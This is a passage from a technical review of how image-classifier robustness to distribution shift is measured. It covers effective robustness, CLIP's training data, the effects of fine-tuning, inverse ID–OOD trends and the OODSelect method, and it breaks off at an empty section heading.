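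Models that did better than expected on synthetic shifts mostly did not do better than expected on natural ones, which suggests that coping with damaged pictures is not a sign of sound features in general. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. ImageNetV2 is a lenient test of shortcuts, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts. A few individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, but models trained on them gained little on new datasets.

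The renditions in ImageNet-R were an exception. A model trained on heavily distorted pictures had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on them, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also improved its OOD accuracy by 5.7 points. These results fit the hypothesis that ordinary networks rely on texture. But similar methods gave little or no benefit on most of the other natural shifts, so high effective robustness on one test set is weak evidence that a model relies less on other kinds of shortcuts.

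The only change that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more diverse data, and in 2020 the gains were small. Taori and colleagues report effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points for the main outliers among accurate models. One of these, a network trained using 300 million images from an internal Google collection, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Within ImageNet, training on as little as 1/32 of the images or 1/8 of the classes changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

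### CLIP rises above the line

The first large gains came in 2021 with CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on natural shifts by up to 75%. This may be because CLIP had not trained on ImageNet and so could not have learned ImageNet's own shortcuts, but CLIP also differed from earlier models in its data, use of language and training objective.

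Part of the gain comes from class names rather than visual cues. Some of the shifted datasets use broader categories than ImageNet, such as "person". ImageNet has no class for "person", so researchers score an ImageNet model on that category by pooling its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each dataset's own class names, its average effective robustness rose by five points, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets.

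In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the main explanations for CLIP's robustness one at a time. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained CLIP-style models on the pictures with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with class labels. Both groups of models followed roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as the original CLIP.

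They also did the reverse experiment, keeping a diverse set of pictures and removing nearly all the language. The pictures came from YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on shifted test sets. A network trained first on the pictures alone, and then on labels found by searching the captions for class names, scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage came almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that zero-shot models pretrained on any of six large image-text collections were robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while those pretrained on ImageNet pictures with captions were not.

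Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred wordings of the class descriptions that CLIP compares with an image. Some raised effective robustness, but only because they made CLIP less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, as with the earlier half-guessing network.

CLIP's advantage also depends on the type of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than comparable standard models on natural shifts, but generally not on other types. If web training had removed shortcuts in general, the advantage should have extended to those other shifts.

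### Which training images made the difference

A diverse training set could help in at least two ways. It could contain more examples that contradict a shortcut, such as cows on beaches, so that the model learns to use better features. Or it could contain images like those in the test sets, so the tests are no longer OOD for the model.

Exact copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched that data for duplicates of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed CLIP's overall accuracy on a dataset by more than 0.1 percentage points.

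Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, went further and removed near matches too. They combined ImageNet's training set with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they used a CLIP model to find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining data.

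Removing near matches to ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, took out 8.3 million pictures and reduced accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. The baseline for ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the new model still had an effective robustness of roughly 30 points. On ObjectNet, removing near matches made almost no difference (44.0% before and 43.7% after).

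But the procedure removed only sketches that resembled a particular test image. A sketch of a cat might survive and still help a model to recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in one of these reduced training sets, about 11 million, were still renditions. They then built a set of 57 million pictures that contained almost only photographs, and compared CLIP models trained on different sets of this size. These are the average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong type:

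| Training pictures (about 57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when trained without them, so most of its apparent robustness to this shift came from having seen renditions in training. A model that scores high on ImageNet-R may have learned to recognise shapes, but it may instead have learned separate cues for drawings, some of which could be spurious.

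On the photographic test sets ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Renditions therefore don't explain CLIP's advantage on these sets. More varied backgrounds and viewpoints in the web photographs might explain it, which would support reading effective robustness as a sign of fewer shortcuts. But the experiment did not vary those factors, and only a direct measurement would show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds.

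### Fine-tuning erodes the advantage

CLIP's advantage shrinks when a classifier is fitted to its features with ImageNet's training data. When Radford and colleagues did this, accuracy rose on ImageNet and on its close copy, ImageNetV2, but fell on four other test sets, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). They also trained classifiers on between one and 128 examples per class, and effective robustness fell as the number of examples grew.

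Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed other pretrained networks through fine-tuning, which is further training on the data of a particular task. Effective robustness rose at first and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had a substantial amount. Without fine-tuning, an image classifier with no language component matched the effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP, though the classifier's ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

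When fine-tuning raises a model's ID accuracy, some of the gain may come from ImageNet's shortcuts and some from harmless knowledge of how ImageNet's makers chose and labelled pictures. Effective robustness does not distinguish between the two. When the effective robustness of Andreassen and colleagues' networks peaked, their predictions were remarkably unlike those of standard models, which suggests that they used somewhat different features. But their OOD accuracy was still rising while their effective robustness fell. In the example with a slope of 0.7, suppose that fine-tuning raises ID accuracy from 84.1% to 93.3% and OOD accuracy from 80% to 86%. The line now predicts an OOD accuracy of 85.3%, so effective robustness falls from 4.2 points to 0.7, although the model makes fewer mistakes on both test sets.

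Fine-tuning does not have to remove the advantage. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. For CLIP, this improved accuracy under distribution shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods without reducing ImageNet accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and found only a slight decline in OOD performance after training converged. Peak OOD performance averaged 73% when all the weights were fine-tuned and 61% when only a final linear layer was. Effective robustness could still have fallen, because it is measured relative to a baseline and these percentages are absolute.

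### Home advantage or harder pictures?

A model that never trained on the ID dataset can help explain why scores fall between an ID and an OOD test. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, enlarged CIFAR-10's small images to fit them, and restricted their answers to CIFAR-10's ten classes. The networks had trained on neither CIFAR-10 nor its reproduction, CIFAR-10.2, so their training should not have favoured the original test over the reproduction.

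The networks lost less accuracy on the new pictures than other models did, forming a separate line closer to equal accuracy than the usual one but still below it. The smaller loss points to a bias towards patterns in CIFAR-10's training data, because the networks should have lost as much as other models if the usual fall had nothing to do with training on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to pictures that are harder for current methods, since the networks should have scored about the same on both sets if the new pictures were no harder than the old ones.

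This is among the better evidence that a generic benchmark picks up something about shortcuts without anyone naming a cue, because a bias towards patterns that stop working on new data is close to being a shortcut. But the patterns could also include a typical image style or way of framing objects. Harder pictures may not explain all of the remaining accuracy loss either, since ImageNet networks have their own shortcuts, which could work less well on the new set. Zero-shot CLIP models complicate the comparison because they lay only slightly above the usual line and below the ImageNet networks.

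In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that results like these do not show that one group of models is more robust. Every model does better on data that resembles its training data. If the ID test resembles one group's training data, the other group's ID scores are low relative to its OOD scores, which makes that other group appear robust.

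They showed this by comparing models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD set and changing the ID test. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models when the ID test came from ImageNet, but mostly below them when it used held-out YFCC pictures. The OOD scores were the same in both comparisons.

Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training distribution:

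logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b,

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted constants. The baseline becomes a plane instead of a line. On CIFAR-10.2, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pictures and tested on four shifted versions of ImageNet, it fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. The plane also fitted much better. For the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

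Some of this improvement is expected, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the LAION models as well, and a second ID score makes it easier to tell the two groups apart. However, models trained on mixtures of the two datasets also lay close to the plane, which the extra constant does not guarantee. Most of the larger LAION models left out of the fit were close to it too. The average effective robustness of those models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

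The contents of the second ID test set pose a more serious difficulty. LAION includes many renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably does too. Accuracy on that set would then already reflect how well a model recognises drawings, and subtracting its effect would remove part of what ImageNet-R measures. This adjustment makes sense for testing whether a training method generalises beyond its data, but it is less helpful for testing whether a model relies on texture. Shi and colleagues also note that their method requires full knowledge of the training data, which outsiders do not have for most leading commercial models.

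### Is the residual a better shortcut detector?

The two-feature example of cows and camels shows what the residual adds and what it misses. Suppose the baseline models all give the landscape a weight of 0.5 and differ only in how clearly they detect the animal's shape. We then compare three classifiers that detect the shape equally well but give the landscape different weights. As before, r is the share of the link between landscape and animal that remains in the test set.

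| Weight on the landscape | OOD accuracy, r = 0.8 | Effective robustness, r = 0.8 | OOD accuracy, r = 0 | Effective robustness, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | +2.3 | 84.1% | +13.2 |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 0 | 81.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 89.8% | −0.9 | 76.0% | −7.3 |

At r = 0.8, effective robustness corrects the misleading order of the raw scores because it accounts for the ID accuracy that the shortcut adds. A benchmark that weakens a spurious link only slightly can still produce a useful residual, if the shift does not also disturb other features that the models use to different degrees. But the differences are small, and with a few thousand test images, a gap of one or two points could be chance.

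The middle row shows the main weakness. That classifier relies on the landscape and loses almost ten points when the link disappears, yet its effective robustness is zero because every baseline model relies on the landscape to the same degree. The residual measures how a model differs from the baseline, so a shortcut that all of them share does not affect it. This matters in practice because ImageNet's baseline models all learned from the same pictures.

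The choice of baseline also changes the result. If the baseline models gave the landscape a weight of 1 instead of 0.5, the middle classifier would have an effective robustness of +7.7 points at r = 0. It might then seem unusually robust, although neither the classifier nor the test set had changed. An old baseline can inflate a new model's effective robustness in the same way.

The shape of the baseline can matter too. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would give many of these models large positive or negative residuals that reflect only how the pictures were selected, so they used a line with a bend.

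A residual is therefore most informative when the models were trained on the same data, the ID test matches those data, and no model gained OOD accuracy by giving up ID accuracy. Under these conditions, a model well below the line deserves a closer look, but a model on the line may still depend on any shortcut that the other models also use.

### Are the old test sets still out-of-distribution?

All these measures assume that the OOD set differs from the models' training data. That assumption has become doubtful for models trained on much of the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures in LAION with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage as ImageNet-C. They argue that a good score on ImageNet-C is no longer enough to tell whether a model generalises or was trained on similar images.

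Their replacement applies six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare online. The distortions rebuild a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, cover parts of it with stickers, break it into bent vertical lines, add digital glitches, overlay geometric shapes, or alter the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each has five levels of intensity. The photographs come from ImageNet and are sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

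LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C was about 40 units away. Li and colleagues also cite the lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is more out-of-distribution, but this evidence is weaker because pictures can be hard without being unfamiliar. To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, they fine-tuned a large network on training pictures with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so unfamiliarity explains much of the original difficulty.

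LAION-C also separates models that older benchmarks place close together. The accuracy of nine models pretrained on LAION images had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common OOD sets. But Li and colleagues say they have not fully explored why some models do badly on particular distortions, or which visual cues the models use.

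The design also depends on hypotheses. Li and colleagues chose distortions to test particular abilities, such as combining information from the whole image, coping with missing texture and adjusting to local lighting. These distortions provide little information about other spurious features, and most of them leave at least part of the background visible.

Li and colleagues tested 19 volunteers in a laboratory and found that the best models, from 2024 or earlier, matched or beat the best volunteer on most distortions. The models' lead was large for stickers, geometric shapes and the brightness checkerboard. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels to do well on some of these pictures. If so, a classifier that has learned that boats appear on water can still label a picture correctly when stickers hide the boat, and the benchmark would count this shortcut as robustness.

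## Re-analyses: exceptions to the line and failures hidden by averaging

Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides from five hospitals, is one of the clearest exceptions to accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The task is binary, so the worst of these models did no better than guessing, even though their ID accuracy was about the same as that of the best.

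Comparisons like this are the strongest argument for generic benchmarks. When a single model loses accuracy, the new images may just be harder. But if two models are equally accurate on ID data and one does far worse on the same new images, harder images can't be the whole explanation. The models must have learned different things, and we can detect this without having guessed what those things were.

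The difference need not be a shortcut, though. Suppose that a linear classifier of cows and camels uses the animal's shape and also the tint of the photograph, which was exactly 0 in every training picture. The weight w on the tint has no effect on any training prediction, so ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value. If the shape has mean y and variance 1, as before, every such classifier has an ID accuracy of 84.1%. Now suppose that a new camera gives every picture a tint of c. Then

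OOD accuracy = ½Φ(1 + wc) + ½Φ(1 − wc),

which is 84.1% when wc is 0, 73.9% when it is 1, and 57.9% when it is 2. The tint never went with either label during training, so it was not a spurious feature and no classifier relied on it as a shortcut. The test set has exposed an accident of the starting weights. Unfamiliar dyes on tissue slides could have a similar effect. The test hospital in Camelyon17 also contributed only ten slides, so a model that copes badly with the dyes on a few of them can lose many points at once.

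### What changing the random seed does

D'Amour and colleagues measured how much of this variation comes from chance. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, varying only the seed and the starting weights of the new final layer. They tested all the networks on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and on ObjectNet. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

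| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of 50 copies should differ by about 4.5 standard deviations. For ResNet-50, that gap is half a point on ImageNet, 11 points on pixelated pictures and one point on ObjectNet.

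The ObjectNet differences were larger than chance errors would produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), while those on ImageNet were not (p = 0.203). But the ObjectNet differences were tiny compared with the accuracy that all the networks lost. If a shortcut such as relying on the usual camera angle lowers accuracy on ObjectNet, all 50 networks must have relied on it to nearly the same degree.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, the spurious feature improves ID accuracy, so every well-trained copy learns it. In a failure of underspecification, the seed determines which features a copy uses. Variation between copies is a sign only of underspecification, because a shortcut that models reliably learn in ordinary training, such as the landscape in the two-feature example, lowers every copy's score by a similar amount.

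The ImageNet-C scores also give little support to the idea that some copies had generally sounder features. Copies that did well on one kind of corruption did not reliably do well on another. The 95% intervals for these correlations all included zero, but with 50 and 30 networks they were wide enough to include moderate correlations too.

Average scores hid many differences on individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures in the classes that ObjectNet covers, and for 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. Because accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, much of the disagreement there must be between two wrong answers, so 50.9% is not the share of pictures on which one copy used a better feature.

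D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with a medical classifier. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of pictures (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies showed almost the same match between stated confidence and actual results on four familiar cameras, but clearly differed from each other on the new one. A clinic could use such a test to reject a copy without a theory about which cues it used, but would not learn whether the copy had relied on colour, sharpness or something else.

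To find out which cue a model used, D'Amour and colleagues turned to targeted tests. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured for each profession

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

The expected value is zero for a model that does not associate the profession with either sex. The copies' ordinary scores (correlations with human ratings) all lay between 0.87 and 0.90, but their reliance on gendered associations varied substantially. However, the researchers had to think of gender before they could measure this reliance.

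### Inverse trends and the choice of models

An inverse trend, in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, would point more directly to a broken cue than scatter in OOD accuracy among models of equal ID accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found such trends in Camelyon17 and argued that earlier surveys had missed them by sampling too narrow a range of models.

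They started with ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained on the tumour slides with different seeds. They froze each network and retrained only its last layer, a linear classifier, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 ordinary models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that forces models to differ. It trains 24 classifiers together on the same frozen features h, and minimises

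classification loss + λ Σₓ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where the sums run over training images and pairs of classifiers, and λ was 10. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) describes which features would most change the score of classifier i's preferred answer. The product of two gradients is large if both classifiers respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes each classifier towards features that the others neglect. Nobody has to name those features. This added 24,000 models.

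Among the ordinary models built on any one network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, mostly because of differences in training time. The effect was small. The close-up plots in Teney and colleagues' appendix cover only about two percentage points on each axis. The pattern was much clearer among the more varied models, whose OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then declined. Some of them did better at the new hospital than the ordinary models but worse on ID data.

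Mixing in random guesses can raise effective robustness but not OOD accuracy, so it can't explain this gain. The frozen networks already contained features that supported a better rule for the new hospital, but ordinary training produced a different one. This is consistent with reliance on a spurious feature, but also with the memorised labelling errors that Sanyal and colleagues describe. The experiment did not identify the features involved.

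To show how a survey could overlook the trend, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a nearly vertical line of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. A large 2022 survey by Wenzel and colleagues had also reported this pattern. Teney and colleagues add that testing many architectures may not help, because different designs often learn similar solutions.

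Narrow sampling doesn't explain every straight line, though. Miller and colleagues followed networks through 350 passes over the CIFAR-10 training data, and the networks stayed on the line throughout. The researchers did not force the models to use different features, so an inverse trend might still exist among models that ordinary training never produces. But such a trend would be less informative about the models people use.

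Teney and colleagues also examined five other datasets, which they say they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. On these datasets they used only standard training methods, with ten seeds each, and recorded the scores after every pass.

| Task | What changes in the test | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Assign research abstracts to 172 subjects | Time period | Clear trade-off |
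| Tell water birds from land birds (Waterbirds) | Usual link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Detect toxic comments (CivilComments) | Score for the worst group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
| Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | Time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| Predict whether a patient will return to hospital | Time period | Mostly positive |

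They count inverse patterns in four of the five datasets, but the four are not equally relevant to unanticipated shortcuts. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset built around a known cue, the background, and CivilComments groups comments by the identities they mention. The other three datasets change only the time period, and one showed a clear trade-off, one a slight one and one almost none. Even in the abstracts, some of the trade-off may come from changes in how common each subject was, because the comparison included methods that rebalance the subjects or adjust for their frequency.

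The paper is therefore good evidence that inverse trends occur, but weak evidence about how often. Teney and colleagues claim only that they occur. When reviewers objected that this was unsurprising, Teney and colleagues quoted published advice to concentrate on ID accuracy. Following that advice can hide a shortcut from a generic benchmark, because researchers who discard models with lower ID accuracy before running the OOD test may discard the ones that avoided the shortcut. The remaining models could then all fail in the same way.

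### An audit of the benchmarks

If an inverse trend suggests that a shift penalises spurious features, a rising trend might suggest that it does not. Salaudeen and colleagues used this reasoning, backed by the formal conditions described earlier, to audit leading OOD datasets. According to Stanford HAI, these came from WILDS and DomainBed, another collection of tasks with data from several domains. Most showed accuracy on the line, so Salaudeen and colleagues consider them misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and they found only a few that were well specified. To find more, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which could change which patients receive an X-ray and on what equipment.

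A later study, also led by Salaudeen but with a largely different team, gives correlations between ID and OOD accuracy for five datasets from the two collections. They are 0.81 for PACS (pictures in four artistic styles), 0.89 for Terra Incognita (the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues), 0.95 for VLCS (photographs from four older datasets) and 0.98 for CivilComments. For Camelyon17, the correlation is 0.99 or 0.80, depending on which hospital supplies the test slides.

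The results for Camelyon17 are hard to reconcile unless the choice of models matters a great deal. Miller and colleagues found a weak relation, Teney and colleagues found an inverse one among models built on the same network, and the later study found a strong positive one. Its 944 models ranged from small, old designs to modern ones, some pretrained and some not. If some of these were poor at the whole task and others were good at it, that difference alone would create a rising trend and make smaller reversals among the good models hard to see. An audit based on the trend could therefore pass or fail the same benchmark depending on who trained the models.

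A rising trend doesn't show that a benchmark is free of spurious correlations, because it can also appear when all the models rely on a cue equally, as with the cow classifiers described earlier. In the Stanford article publicizing the audit, Salaudeen makes a broader claim, describing benchmarks with accuracy on the line as ones that "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore". The trend is still a good reason not to treat success on such a benchmark as evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

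CivilComments shows that the choice of score matters too. The article names it as the text dataset where the audit found spurious correlations to be a concern. Teney and colleagues saw a trade-off in its worst-group score, but the later study found a correlation of 0.98 for average accuracy. Averaging within a dataset may hide important differences, just as the article warns that averaging across datasets can.

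### OODSelect: searching within a benchmark

The later study is *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In it, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for parts of OOD test sets in which better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, needs no labels for backgrounds, patient groups or other suspected cues. It works as follows:

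1. Choose some domains for training and another for the OOD test. For Terra Incognita, models train on pictures from three camera locations and face a fourth in the test.
2. Train many models on the ID data, varying the design, pretraining and settings. The number ranged from 710 for CivilComments to 4,200 for VLCS.
3. Measure each model's ID accuracy and convert it to the probit scale. For every model i and OOD example j, record Zᵢⱼ = 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.
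4. Give each OOD example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model i on the weighted selection is Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ, which also goes onto the probit scale.
5. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise

   corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²,

   where S is the desired number of examples. The second term keeps the selection close to that size.
6. Repeat the search for different values of S.

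Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

In the chest X-ray experiment, models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the OOD test used 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the whole test set but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 X-rays. In Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures but −0.77 on a selection of 1,000.

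The next table shows the largest selections that Salaudeen and colleagues count as having an inverse trend, meaning a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The "rank" column uses only the order of the models' scores, so a few extreme models have less influence on it. The last two columns are for selections of the same size, chosen either at random or from the examples that models most often got wrong.

| OOD test data | All examples | Size of selection | OODSelect | OODSelect, rank | Random | Most often wrong |
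|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
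| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

For the 55,000 X-rays, the paper reports −0.46 in its detailed results but −0.60 in its plot. The detailed figure has a standard error of 0.14, so the two are compatible, but the weaker value is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the reversal.

### Does the search create its own result?

Several checks count against the simplest version of the objection that a search through thousands of pictures will always find some on which strong models happen to fail. The reversal recurred in models that the search never used, which would not be expected if it came from accidental errors by particular models. For the X-rays, it also persisted, in a weaker form, when the search and the final test used different families of architecture. Random selections kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so taking a smaller sample is not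 enough to produce the reversal. The search also largely failed on PACS, whose OOD pictures are sketches, so it does not always find a large selection with an inverse correlation.

These checks still leave some doubt, because Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not pictures. The search had not used the final models, but it had chosen the pictures they were tested on, and they were trained on the same ID data as the earlier models. The results are therefore repeatable for these pictures and for models trained on this data, but they don't show that new pictures from the same source would behave the same way.

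A few unusual models may also account for some of the correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for rank correlations. That is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but the rank correlations for PACS and for hospital 5 in Camelyon17 are positive. For the 1,000 pictures from Terra Incognita, the correlation shrinks from −0.77 to −0.22.

The comparison with the most often misclassified examples is meant to rule out general difficulty and wrong labels as causes, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. In small selections of these examples, almost every model gets almost every example wrong, leaving hardly any variation to correlate with ID accuracy. In somewhat larger selections, of 2,500 to 15,000 X-rays, the correlation was negative, reaching −0.44. Wrong labels could contribute to this, because an accurate model will recognise disease in a lung mislabelled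 as healthy and be marked wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues provide better evidence on this question by testing vision-language models zero-shot on the selected examples. These models' ID accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on the selection for every image dataset reported: 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If wrong labels had caused the inverse trends, more accurate vision-language models should also have scored lower on the selection. The inverse trends therefore seem to depend on what the other models learned from the ID data, as one would expect of a shortcut.

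Salaudeen and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust. Nobody deliberately trained these models on either the ID or the selected data, so both may be OOD for them. But many of the datasets are public, so their training data may instead have included both. The near-perfect correlation on tumour slides may not reflect medical skill, because a model that gives the same answer for nearly every slide will get similar scores on any two sets with a similar share of tumours.

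Differences in annotation guidelines could explain the results for both groups of models without a shortcut. The X-ray collections differ in these guidelines, as well as in their scanners and patients. A model that has learned the training collections' guidelines well will lose points wherever the test collection follows different ones. A vision-language model that never learned those guidelines need not show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues would call this concept shift, and the models would not necessarily be relying on the wrong part of the image.

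### How much of the data does a shortcut affect?

Salaudeen and colleagues stress that some selections contain more than half of the OOD data. A correlation measures how consistently the points fall, not how far, so this fraction does not give the share of cases that a shortcut harms.

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures, and two models each get 60 right on the first 70. On another 23, the model with higher ID accuracy gets 20 right and the weaker model gets 5. On the last 7, the stronger model gets 2 right and the weaker model gets all 7. Overall, the stronger model gets 82 right and the weaker model 72. Without the 23 pictures that favour it, the stronger model scores 80.5% on the remaining 77, and the weaker model scores 87.0%. If other models fall in between, accuracy on this 77% of the data has a strong inverse trend with ID accuracy, but only 7 pictures cause it. The X-ray selection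 also contains 77% of its data, and we can't tell from the correlation alone how many of those 55,000 images are ones that stronger models do worse on.

An inverse selection doesn't require a distribution shift either. In the original example of cows and camels, the landscape points to the wrong animal in 15.9% of the training pictures, such as those of cows on sand. On these pictures, a classifier that uses only the animal's shape is right 84.1% of the time, and one that weights shape and landscape equally is right 67.3% of the time. On all the training pictures, the second classifier is better, by 92.1% to 84.1%, so selecting only the misleading pictures reverses the ranking.

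This calculation shows that averaging can hide reliance on the landscape, and that a search through the models' errors could find the pictures that reveal it without being told about landscapes. But the numbers would be the same if the second feature were the shape of the ears, a core feature that is also sometimes misleading. An inverse selection shows that the better models rely on something that fails on those pictures, but the correct and incorrect answers alone cannot establish whether it is spurious. Running OODSelect on ID test pictures would help show how much of the effect is due to the shift.

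Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it holds in aggregate, because a cue can help on average and still harm a subgroup, for instance when a recommendation system uses a historical link between occupation and gender. This is a good argument for looking beyond averages, but it does not establish that every selection with an inverse trend corresponds to such a subgroup. The abstract of their conference version says, with suitable caution, that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, while another version says "is often".

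### From selected pictures to a cue

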